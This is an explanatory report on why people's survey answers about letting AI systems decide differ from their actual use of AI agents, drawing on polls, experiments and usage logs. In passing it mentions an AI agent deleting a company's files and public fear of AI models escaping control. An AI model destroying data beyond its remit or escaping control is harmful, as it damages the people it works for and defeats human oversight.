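# Public willingness to hand decisions to automated systems, and why survey answers and behaviour differ

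## What handing over control means and how willingness is measured

Most people who answer surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) want humans to make the final decision, but many who use AI products let them act without asking first. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, without human supervision, who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient comes first for a medical procedure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own programming tool, Claude Code, found that new users let the software run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

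These figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different people and concern different decisions, such as a ruling on a prisoner's release and a command in a programmer's own project. To find out whether people act differently from what they say, a researcher has to compare similar people facing similar decisions, and be clear about what a person hands over and how to measure their willingness.

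### From advice to acting alone

Delegation means giving a person or system the authority to make or carry out a decision that one could have made oneself. Taking advice differs because the person still makes the decision, even if the adviser influences it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts and passing some on, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result.

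Authority can pass to software by degrees, as the purchase of a flight shows.

| Step | What the software does | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Compares fares and recommends one | Decides, and buys the ticket herself |
| Acting after approval | Fills in the booking and stops before payment | Says yes, or no purchase takes place |
| Acting with a power to interrupt | Announces a purchase and makes it ten minutes later | Stops it in time, or lets it go ahead |
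| Acting alone | Buys as soon as a fare meets her conditions | Reads the receipt |

From approval onwards, the software has to be an AI agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by buying, sending or running code. The step from approval to interruption changes what happens when the traveller does nothing, which is easy to overlook because she can prevent the purchase in both cases. If she forgets to look at her phone, an agent that needs her approval won't buy the ticket, while one she can only interrupt will buy it, perhaps against her wishes. Approval can also become a formality, even though the user can still refuse. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspects that many of them click by reflex.

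The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a finer scale of ten levels, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. Several of the upper levels differ only in when the system reports what it has done: always, on request, or only when it "decides it is necessary". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In this scheme, the developer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. The same booking software could therefore fit any row of the table above, and how much control a traveller hands over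 depends on the product as well as on her.

Travel surveys suggest that people become less willing to use AI as they give it more control. The cybersecurity company HUMAN Security found that 43% of Americans were comfortable with AI booking travel if they gave final approval before payment. PPC Land's *Americans warm to AI travel planning but won't hand over the wallet* noted that 12% were comfortable, and 82% uncomfortable, with an assistant that kept to their budget and preferences but booked without asking each time. In an Accenture survey of nearly 3,000 consumers, reported by Customer Experience Dive, nearly nine in ten travellers would let AI help them plan, fewer than a third would let it make the final booking decision but not handle the payment, and 7% would let it shop and pay on its own.

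Yet webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026) reported that about half would let AI book a flight or hotel on their behalf. Part of the gap between 7% and 50% may come from differences in who was surveyed. The phrase "on their behalf" also leaves open whether travellers approve the purchase first, and respondents who assume they would are answering a much easier question.

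Experiments also find that people are more willing to use an automated system when they keep the final decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers and then asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants play competing firms in a repeated market game. One group of 100 could hand all pricing to an algorithm for the length of a game, while another 100 could adopt the same algorithm but override any price it suggested. Participants adopted it significantly more often when they could override it. As this report uses the terms, however, the second group was taking advice, so its higher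 adoption rate is not evidence that people were more willing to delegate.

How much a person hands over also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues include reversibility and how closely the delegator monitors the work among the features that distinguish delegated tasks. Letting software buy a refundable ticket hands over less than letting it buy a non-refundable one, even if it buys either without asking for approval.

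### Five ways to measure willingness

Researchers have measured willingness to delegate in at least five ways, and one traveller could give a different answer to each without being inconsistent.

A **general attitude** is an opinion about automation as a whole. Our traveller says yes when asked whether humans should stay in control of decisions about money. She has no particular purchase in mind and may be thinking of banks.

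**Stated willingness** is what a person says they would let a system do in a described case. For example, a pollster might ask someone about an assistant that books flights within her budget, and she might say she would allow it if she could approve the payment. HUMAN Security's figures measure stated willingness. Such questions are more specific than questions about general attitudes, but the respondent still has to imagine the assistant, how competent it is and what mood she would be in that day.

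In a **hypothetical choice**, she has to pick an option in a study, but nobody buys anything as a result. Shown a list of forty fares, she lets the assistant choose, even without her approval, because reading the list is tedious and a bad choice has no consequences for her. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues made hypothetical choices, because no adviser went on to send a message or carry out a task for them.

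A **real-stakes choice** takes effect and changes someone's money or outcome. A traveller offered forty fares may read them herself if the researchers will buy the ticket with money she could otherwise keep. In Normann and colleagues' market game, a participant who handed over pricing had to keep the algorithm's prices until the game ended. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, isolated the effect of stakes by giving different groups the same decision about a charitable donation, which participants could make themselves or delegate. The researchers paid out one donation in ten for some groups and none for others.

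**Usage records** are logs or counts of what users of a working product did. An economist could read them as showing revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose rather than what they say, but the records don't always reflect a choice. The traveller's booking app may show that it bought her last three tickets without asking, but perhaps automatic purchase was on by default and she never found the setting.

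Usage logs can reflect a product's settings and a seller's rules as well as users' willingness. Claude Code's original settings required users to approve each action, and Anthropic notes that part of the later rise in automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. From August 14, 2026, the company made a mode without step-by-step approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so a further rise after that date need not mean that anyone became more willing. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, so the airline's records cannot show how many travellers would be willing to let an agent buy their tickets.

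### Three comparisons that often run together

What people say and what they do may differ because they state a general principle but act in a specific case. Someone can believe that humans should make important decisions and consider a short domestic flight unimportant. Opinions vary even among high-stakes decisions. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, compared with 26% for parole.

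The gap may also be between approving of a system for others and using it oneself. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier research in which people approved of driverless cars programmed to sacrifice their passengers to save others, but preferred not to ride in one. A person's role also matters in other cases. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should not decide on parole is giving an opinion about a decision that was never hers to delegate. She may be answering as someone the system would judge, or as a citizen who has to live under its rulings.

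A difference between a survey answer and an action is a gap between words and deeds only if the decision, the person's role and the degree of control are the same in both. The Rutgers survey and the Claude Code logs differ in all three respects. The survey covers opinions about what institutions should do to other people using a system that makes the final decision, whereas the logs cover programmers' handling of their own work with a system they can still interrupt.

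Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* that much research on delegation captures stated preferences, which may not match what people decide in a live situation. They recorded more than 1,100 choices by 21 chess players. At every turn, players chose either to name a type of piece and let an AI make the move, or to let the AI name the type and make the move themselves. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control, even though the AI then moved it. Counting only who made the moves would therefore have misrepresented the control they were trying to keep.

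People may be more or less willing to hand over decisions in practice than they say they are. A traveller who tells a pollster that she would never let software buy a ticket may leave automatic purchase on for years, while another who likes the idea may back out at the payment page. Possible reasons include convenience, habit and the wish to avoid blame. Giving an opinion has no consequences for the respondent, but people may also click without thinking, so none of these reasons makes behaviour a better guide than survey answers to what a person wants.

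### Designs, samples and effect sizes

In a within-person design, the same people face every condition. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) used one in *Delegating in the Age of AI* to compare each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human. In a between-person design, such as Hüholt and Szech's, researchers randomly assign different people to different conditions, which makes the groups comparable. Within-person designs need fewer participants, but people who see both options may answer with the comparison in mind.

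Surveys find respondents in different ways. A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability panel of 1,320 US adults in summer 2026. The Rutgers survey used a non-probability sample. A market research company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region online, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out, and people who join online survey panels may be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education.

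To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

*d* = (average for the AI − average for the human) / standard deviation

If travellers rate their comfort with an AI booking agent at 4 out of 7 on average and with a human travel agent at 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5. Subtracting the human rating from the AI rating makes *d* negative when people favour the human.

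### From cockpits to algorithm aversion

The first research on sharing control with machines studied trained operators. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the autonomy levels now used for AI agents derive from their ten-level scale. The framework also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation.

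Studies of cockpits and control rooms followed in the 1980s and 1990s. They mainly examined whether operators relied on automation as much as they should. The FAA's chapter, which draws on these studies, warns against both over-reliance and disuse, in which operators ignore the automation or turn it off. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. Two decades later, many respondents in the Rutgers survey favoured a similar limit.

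Pilots and plant operators usually worked with systems that someone else had installed. As algorithms spread to forecasting, hiring and shopping, more people could choose whether to use one, and researchers turned to studying that choice. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues named the reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even when it outperforms humans, "algorithm aversion". Hüholt and Szech point out that the term originally referred to rule-based algorithms; later studies extended it to AI. The opposite, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's, is called "algorithm appreciation".

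Neither term explains why a person refuses to delegate. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that participants made too little use of both the AI and the human, even after learning that each performed better than they did, and that they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may owe more to a wish to decide for oneself. If so, a traveller who turns down an AI booking agent may have no particular objection to AI. Researchers can detect this only if they also offer her a human travel agent.

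## Why answers and behaviour can differ

A traveller can refuse an AI booking agent in a survey, use one a month later and want the same things on both occasions. The following rule is an illustration, not a finding from any study. A person delegates if

expected gain + effort saved + relief from responsibility > value of deciding oneself

Suppose a person wins $10 for answering a question correctly. She is right 70% of the time and an algorithm is right 80% of the time, so delegating raises her expected winnings from $7 to $8. She values deciding for herself at $1.20. When a pollster describes the algorithm and asks whether she would use it, the only benefit she considers is its accuracy, and she says no because the $1.00 gain is less than $1.20. When she faces the actual task, she also considers the effort she would save, which she values at $0.50. The total benefit of $1.50 is more than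 $1.20, so she delegates.

Her survey answer and her behaviour differ only because she left the effort out of her answer. Her skill, the algorithm and her wish to decide are the same in both cases. She would say yes in the survey only if the algorithm were right more than 82% of the time, but she would use it if it were right more than 77% of the time.

People can also say they would use an algorithm and then not use it. Suppose someone values making a decision himself at $0.80, and the algorithm offers him a benefit of $1.00. He tells a pollster he would use it. But to use it he has to set up an account, which takes effort he would pay $0.40 to avoid. That reduces the benefit to $0.60, which is less than $0.80, so he makes the decision himself.

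Relief from responsibility was zero in both cases, but it can matter when a decision affects someone else. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who had ChatGPT transfer money for them gave the recipient less, perhaps because delegating made them feel less bad about being selfish. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people may reasonably want to take responsibility for their own choices even if they make more mistakes. Experiments measure how much people value deciding for themselves by making them give up money to keep control.

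The rule assumes that people know what they want, how accurate the algorithm is and what using it involves. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have questioned these assumptions to explain gaps between what people say and what they do, and their explanations do not all predict a gap in the same direction.

### General opinions and particular acts

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Almost every hotel and restaurant they visited served them courteously. He then wrote to each one asking whether it would accept Chinese guests, and nearly all that answered said no. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts this study and the decades of doubt that followed about whether attitudes predict behaviour. Critics pointed out that the person who answered the letter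 may not have been the person who served the couple. But other studies also found little connection between attitudes and acts. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed them and reported correlations rarely above 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, offered an explanation that most of the field came to accept. A behaviour has a target, an action, a context and a time. An attitude predicts the behaviour well only if the two match on at least the target and the action. The opinion that AI should stay under human control has a target, AI, but no particular action. Letting an app buy a ticket to Denver on Tuesday has all four elements, so on this account the opinion would not predict it well.

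Eight studies tested whether attitudes predict an act better when they are about that specific act, varying only how closely the two matched. General attitudes had a correlation of 0.13 with single acts, compared with 0.54 for attitudes to the act itself. General attitudes therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour (the correlation squared), and specific attitudes for about 29%.

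General attitudes can still help predict patterns of behaviour. In a study of religion that Ajzen and colleagues describe, general religious attitudes predicted individual acts poorly but correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with a total across 100 acts. Someone's view of automation may likewise predict how many of fifty decisions she hands over in a year, but be a poor guide to any single decision, such as the ticket to Denver.

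This explanation predicts that people's opinions are only weakly linked to what they do, but not whether approval will be higher or lower than use. The link can be weak even when the totals are the same. For example, 30% of people could approve of booking agents and 30% could use one, with no overlap between the two groups.

The evidence suggests that closely matched questions predict behaviour better than general ones, as this explanation requires, but matching does not completely close the gap between answers and behaviour. Across several meta-analyses, people's intentions correlated at 0.53 with their later behaviour. People who do not intend to exercise, use condoms or go for cancer screening rarely do so, but between 26% and 57% of those who intend to do these things fail to.

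A "no" in a survey is more reliable than a "yes" for exercise, but there is reason to doubt that this holds for delegation. Exercise takes effort, while handing a task to software usually saves effort, so people who don't follow their intentions may end up delegating.

Intentions also predict behaviour less well as time passes. In research on condom use, intentions correlated at 0.60 with behaviour a month later, but at only 0.12 after a year. Answers about AI agents may lose predictive value at least as fast, since the agent a respondent had in mind may change considerably within a year.

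### What people say they would pay

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose. They have mostly studied it by asking people what they would pay for something and then having them, or a similar group, actually pay. People usually overstate the amount. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which combined 462 observations from 87 studies, found that they overstated it by a factor of two.

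*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid in 83 cases from 28 studies. The stated amount was 2.6 times the real one on average, but the median ratio was only 1.35, because a few studies found very large differences. The gap also grew with the stated amount. The paper's model predicts almost no gap when people say they would pay $10, but predicts that the stated amount will be twice the real one when they say $32.50.

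If saying yes to an AI booking agent in a survey is like saying yes to any other new product, this literature predicts that surveys will exaggerate how many people will use one. Many people assume the opposite, that people reject AI in surveys and then use it anyway. That pattern would need another explanation.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to expect the size of the gap between answers and behaviour to depend on the question. It reviews 57 studies in which people chose between described options. In several, respondents overstated how likely they were to buy something, but not how much they valued one feature relative to another. For example, shoppers exaggerated how likely they were to buy steak, but not how much extra they would pay for a better cut. A survey might therefore overestimate how many travellers would use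 a booking agent, yet accurately measure how much they care whether it asks before paying.

The direction of the bias also varies. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias. Transport studies nearly always found some, often with hypothetical values lower than real ones. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, people valued avoiding a hypothetical unexpected wait at only 70% of the value they put on avoiding a real one.

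This result may be more relevant to delegation than the studies of steak or hunting permits, because saving time and tedium is much of what automation offers. People who underestimate how unpleasant it will be to compare forty fares will also underestimate how much they will want software to do it. The traveller who overlooked $0.50 of effort made this kind of error.

A study of food choices in the same review supports the same conclusion. Participants gave more weight to information about taste when they had to buy and eat the product, and more weight to information about health risks when the choice was hypothetical. People may similarly think more about what could go wrong with AI when they answer a survey, and more about convenience when they have a ticket to buy.

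Hypothetical bias could produce a gap between survey answers and behaviour in either direction. People may overstate their willingness to delegate when doing so requires money or effort, and understate it when delegating saves them money or effort. Sunstein and Gaffe cite early evidence that people rely on algorithmic advice more consistently in actual judgements than in hypothetical ones, though they treat the question as open.

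If people answer the same way whether or not a decision has consequences, the hypothetical format does not explain the gap. Researchers can also try to reduce hypothetical bias, for example with a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys. According to *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, these scripts lower stated values by about 20%. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, found that it also helps to tell people that their answers may have consequences, or to ask afterwards how certain they are. These remedies work even though researchers have not settled why the bias occurs, and Murphy and colleagues found no theory to guide their choice of variables.

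### Opinions formed during the interview

The explanations so far assume that respondents have an opinion before anyone asks. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse questioned this, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers given two years apart agreed no more closely than answers given four years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over the longer interval. The pattern was consistent with a small group holding firm opinions and a much larger one answering more or less at random.

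John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold many considerations for and against a policy, and answer according to whichever come to mind. Someone who has just read about an AI agent deleting a company's files will probably favour human control, but the same person may be much keener on delegation after spending an hour on an expenses form.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people also construct their preferences while choosing. In experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, he offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second, so choosing and pricing produced opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so real stakes don't guarantee a settled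 preference. The layout of a payment page may influence a traveller's choice just as the wording of a question influences a survey answer.

If people form their opinions only when asked, their answers could shift in either direction depending on the wording, the previous question and the week's news. On this account, the gap between answers and behaviour should be largest among people with no experience of AI agents. Their answers should be less stable than those of regular users and a poorer guide to what they do.

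Research on other subjects suggests that attitudes predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, participants rated their interest in five types of puzzle, some after working on them and others after seeing only descriptions and solved examples. Everyone then had 15 minutes to play with any of the puzzles. The correlation between stated interest and behaviour was just over 0.5 among those who had tried the puzzles and about 0.2 among the others. A later meta-analysis traced the advantage of direct experience to more stable attitudes.

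People's answers also predict their behaviour better when they have something at stake. Students' views on a proposed graduation exam predicted individual acts of protest, such as signing a petition, much better among those the exam would affect most (correlations of 0.60 to 0.74) than among those it would affect least (0.24 to 0.42). If the same holds for AI, a survey on automated parole will be a poor guide to how a prisoner offered an automated hearing would respond, because few respondents expect to face one.

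Interviewing the same people twice, with different wording each time, would test whether they already had an opinion. If people who had never used an agent gave the same answer both times, they probably hadn't made it up on the spot.

### Citizens, consumers and respectable answers

A person can also have two settled opinions, and which one they give depends on the question. The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy skiing there, which was their preference as consumers, but as citizens nearly all of them opposed building the resort.

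Questions about AI often mix what people want as a general rule with what they would choose for themselves. Whether banks should let software decide on loans is a question about a rule for everyone, including people a mistake might harm. A loan applicant who clicks "instant decision" is choosing only for herself. She can consistently want every bank to offer a human review and still take the faster route.

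This explanation predicts that people will be more restrictive when answering policy questions than in their own use. A researcher could test this by asking the same people what banks should be allowed to do and what they would choose for themselves. If both answers were equally restrictive and people still took the instant decision, a difference in roles could not explain the gap. Hüholt and Szech conclude from their experiments that preferences about AI's involvement change when people have to make the decision themselves.

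People who answer as citizens may also have a reason to answer strategically. Haghani and colleagues cite an experiment in which respondents deliberately misrepresented their preferences to influence policy. But they also cite field experiments suggesting that people answer truthfully when they think their answers have more than a weak chance of affecting a policy. People who believe a survey could affect policy may therefore answer more or less truthfully, depending on whether they think honesty will get them the policy they want.

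Respondents may also give answers that make them look good, to others or to themselves. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared hypothetical with real payments and found that people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for an ordinary voucher. The researchers suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a hypothetical donation lets them do so without spending money. They added that real donations may bring the same pleasure, so observing actual payments does not remove the influence of self-image.

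The respectable answer to a question about AI depends on who is asking. Telling a pollster that a human should decide on parole sounds responsible, and telling a manager that one uses AI every day may sound modern. People who want to make a good impression would therefore understate their willingness to rely on AI in the first case and overstate it in the second.

If answers and behaviour differ because people hide their real views, methods that get around this should predict behaviour better than direct questions do. Psychologists tried disguised questions and physical signs such as sweating and pupil size. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few studies checked whether these measures predicted behaviour, and those that did found that direct questions predicted it better. Concealment is therefore a doubtful general explanation for the difference, though it may still matter on subjects where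 one answer is clearly more respectable than the other.

### Choices that do not show what people want

The remaining explanation is that the problem lies in the behaviour. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, choice comes first and a preference is only a formal description of it. On this view, a traveller who leaves automatic purchase switched on prefers it, even if she says otherwise.

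The economist Amartya Sen criticised this view in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that economists overestimated how hard it is to learn what people want by talking to them, and underestimated how hard it is to infer it from what they do. In *Rational Fools* he added that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think they should even when it leaves them worse off. For example, an employee may use an AI scheduling tool she dislikes because her colleagues depend on a shared calendar.

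Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ when people accept a default, face a complicated choice, have little experience, respond to marketing or weigh the present against the future.

Some evidence on defaults comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Employees were free to choose under either system, so the difference probably reflects inertia rather than a new desire to save. The same inertia may keep automatic purchase switched on in a booking app.

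Delay can also make people act differently from how they planned. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person counts anything after today at half its value. Suppose the investment is checking an AI agent's work, which takes effort today and prevents trouble tomorrow. If a pollster asks the person about checking next week, both the cost and the benefit are halved, so the net value is −2 + 3 = 1 and she says she would check. When the day comes, only the benefit is halved, so the net value is −4 + 3 = −1 and she lets the work through unchecked. She hands over more control than she said she would, even though her answer was sincere.

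Mistaken beliefs can also make behaviour a poor guide to preferences. American workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so those who put all their savings into such shares were probably not seeking risk. Similarly, a user who switches on an agent while wrongly believing that it will ask before paying does not reveal that she is willing to let it spend her money without asking.

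Employers and sellers can also remove the choice. If a company requires its staff to use an AI assistant, the number of users measures compliance. If a bank closes its telephone line, customers who use the chatbot may have no alternative. In both cases, behaviour overstates willingness. Behaviour understates willingness when a seller forbids delegation, as United Airlines does with automated booking agents.

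Researchers can test all of these explanations by removing the default or the pressure. One firm required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join the savings plan, and about 95% answered. The share who joined was between the share who joined when they had to sign up and the share under automatic enrolment, somewhat closer to the latter. A booking app could make new users choose between approving each purchase and automatic buying, with neither option preselected. If as many people chose automatic buying as had it under the old default, inertia would not be a good explanation for its use.

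### Which measure deserves more weight

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers because an answer commits people to nothing. The savings research supports this preference. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

Choices with consequences can also predict real use better than hypothetical choices. Haghani and colleagues describe a study by Wlömert and Eggers in which people chose between music streaming services before a new one launched. Choices with consequences were better at predicting what the same people did five months after the launch.

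Beshears and colleagues, however, think it would be odd to work out what is good for someone without considering what she says about it. They note that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year in an attempt to do so. These attempts are hard to explain if each cigarette is taken as proof of a preference for smoking. They respond to the objection that people use surveys to make an impression by saying that people use their behaviour in the same way.

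*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument against assuming that behaviour is better evidence than survey answers. Economists often infer how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But people who take these jobs are not typical, and they have to judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. The behaviour of early users of AI agents is hard to interpret for the same reasons, because these users are probably more comfortable with software than most people and may not know how often an agent makes mistakes.

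The dispute stems from a disagreement about what a preference is. One view is that a preference is just a summary of a person's choices, so no survey answer can count against it. The other is that people have preferences before they choose, so their answers and choices are both evidence of those preferences, and either can mislead. The second view fits the evidence better. On the first, an employer who changed its staff's choices by changing a form would also have changed what they prefer.

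On that view, how much weight each measure deserves depends on what a researcher wants to know. Behaviour under similar settings is the better guide to how many people will use a product. Usage records cannot show whether users approve of how much control they have given up, so researchers have to ask them. For public rules, such as whether software may decide on parole, most citizens have no relevant behaviour to observe, so their stated views are most of the available evidence.

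Beshears and colleagues also put more weight on active decisions than on defaults, and on choices made by people who are confident about them or experienced. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee reduces the chance of paying it again the next month by a third, so the early fees look like mistakes rather than a preference for paying late. By the same reasoning, a traveller who still lets a software agent buy her tickets after it has booked the wrong date reveals more about her willingness than one who switched it on yesterday.

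In their view, none of this entitles a government to overrule people whose words and actions conflict. They would allow official advice, or a default that anyone can opt out of, when different measures all indicate that people are acting against their own interests. They would leave the decision to the person concerned when the measures conflict.

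## What people tell opinion surveys

The share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from half in late 2024 to 72% by the summer of 2026, according to the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers survey series that has polled Americans three times since October 2024. Personal use rose from 45% to 68%. Among employed adults, use for work rose from 32% to 44%. Now 27% of adults use AI every day.

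Confidence did not rise with use. In August 2026, about 46% of Americans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same share as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Experience with chatbots is unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, so some respondents may have been thinking more about the government, or the companies close to it, than about the software. If so, their answers are a poor guide to what they would let the software do.

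Half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and the share who were angry about it rose from 19% to 30%. Among daily users, 48% were worried, which implies about 51% of everyone else were. A gap of only three points suggests that few people avoid AI because they worry about it, or that other reasons for using it outweigh the worry.

Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, parole and the monitor's other high-stakes matters. Between 45% and 54% said that it should not be used for these decisions at all, although pollsters often conclude that people want a human to check what AI does. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, so fewer than 44% accepted any role for it in hiring and fewer than 36% in parole.

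Someone who rejects AI in hiring may object on principle or may think AI is bad at it. Gallup (2026) asked Americans how well AI does various tasks. For several tasks, more people than before rated AI about as good as a human, and fewer rated it better than a human. For hiring recommendations, the share who thought AI did worse than people hardly changed.

### Keeping AI under human control

General questions about human control get much more one-sided answers. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that nearly as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting the workforce, and that about half wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation.

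The poll measured a general attitude. Respondents could call several goals highly important without giving anything up for them, and the question did not mention any particular decision. "Human control" can also mean different things. The poll appeared at a time of public concern that powerful AI models might escape control and hurt people. Someone with that fear can still be happy to let an agent renew her car insurance. Another respondent who gave the same answer may have meant that a person should approve every decision, which would rule out using the agent.

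People who want human control of AI may still distrust the humans who have it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents harming it, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

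People are also firm about some specific uses. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the same poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. More reliable AI would remove the second objection but not the first, and since most respondents agreed with both statements, the poll can't show how many would change their minds.

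### How support falls as AI gets more authority

The clearest way to find out how much authority people would give AI is to keep the task the same and change only what the AI may do. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) did this in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents could accept AI working on its own, accept it with a final review by a human, or reject it.

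When asked about translation for a patient, 78% of respondents accepted AI in some form, including 26% who would let it work alone and 52% who wanted a human to review the result. Another 12% wanted no AI at all. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted it to have no part. Acceptance therefore depended on the task as well as on how much authority AI had. Respondents were about five times as likely to let AI translate alone as to let it decide a claim alone, even though a bad translation can also do a patient serious harm. Many may have seen translation as a service to the patient and a claim decision as a way for the insurer to save money.

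Willingness also varied with income and education. Among upper-income adults, 86% were open to AI ordering prescription refills, alone or with review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. The researchers do not explain the difference. One possibility is that people with less money expect more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

The consulting firm Accenture has measured a similar decline among shoppers. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report on 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. The firm surveyed them online between January 7 and 22, 2026, according to the trade publication Chain Store Age. The report distinguishes several levels of delegation and illustrates the highest three with sample instructions.

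| Level | Sample instruction | What the shopper still does | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | None given | Works with the agent | 85% |
| Task execution | "Organize a return for my shoes." | Decides what the agent should do | 74% |
| Delegated decision-making | Choose a family holiday under $2,000 | Checks the choice and approves payment | 32% |
| Autonomous purchasing | Take over the grocery shopping for $200 a week | Sets the budget and preferences | 9% |

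Support falls by 42 percentage points, to 32%, when the agent chooses what to buy, and by another 23 points, to 9%, when it also pays without asking. The second fall is larger in relative terms, since fewer than a third of those who would let an agent choose would also let it complete the purchase. Under Accenture's definition, the 32% would still approve the agent's choice before any money is spent. They therefore keep the final purchasing decision, although they are sometimes described as willing to leave it to AI.

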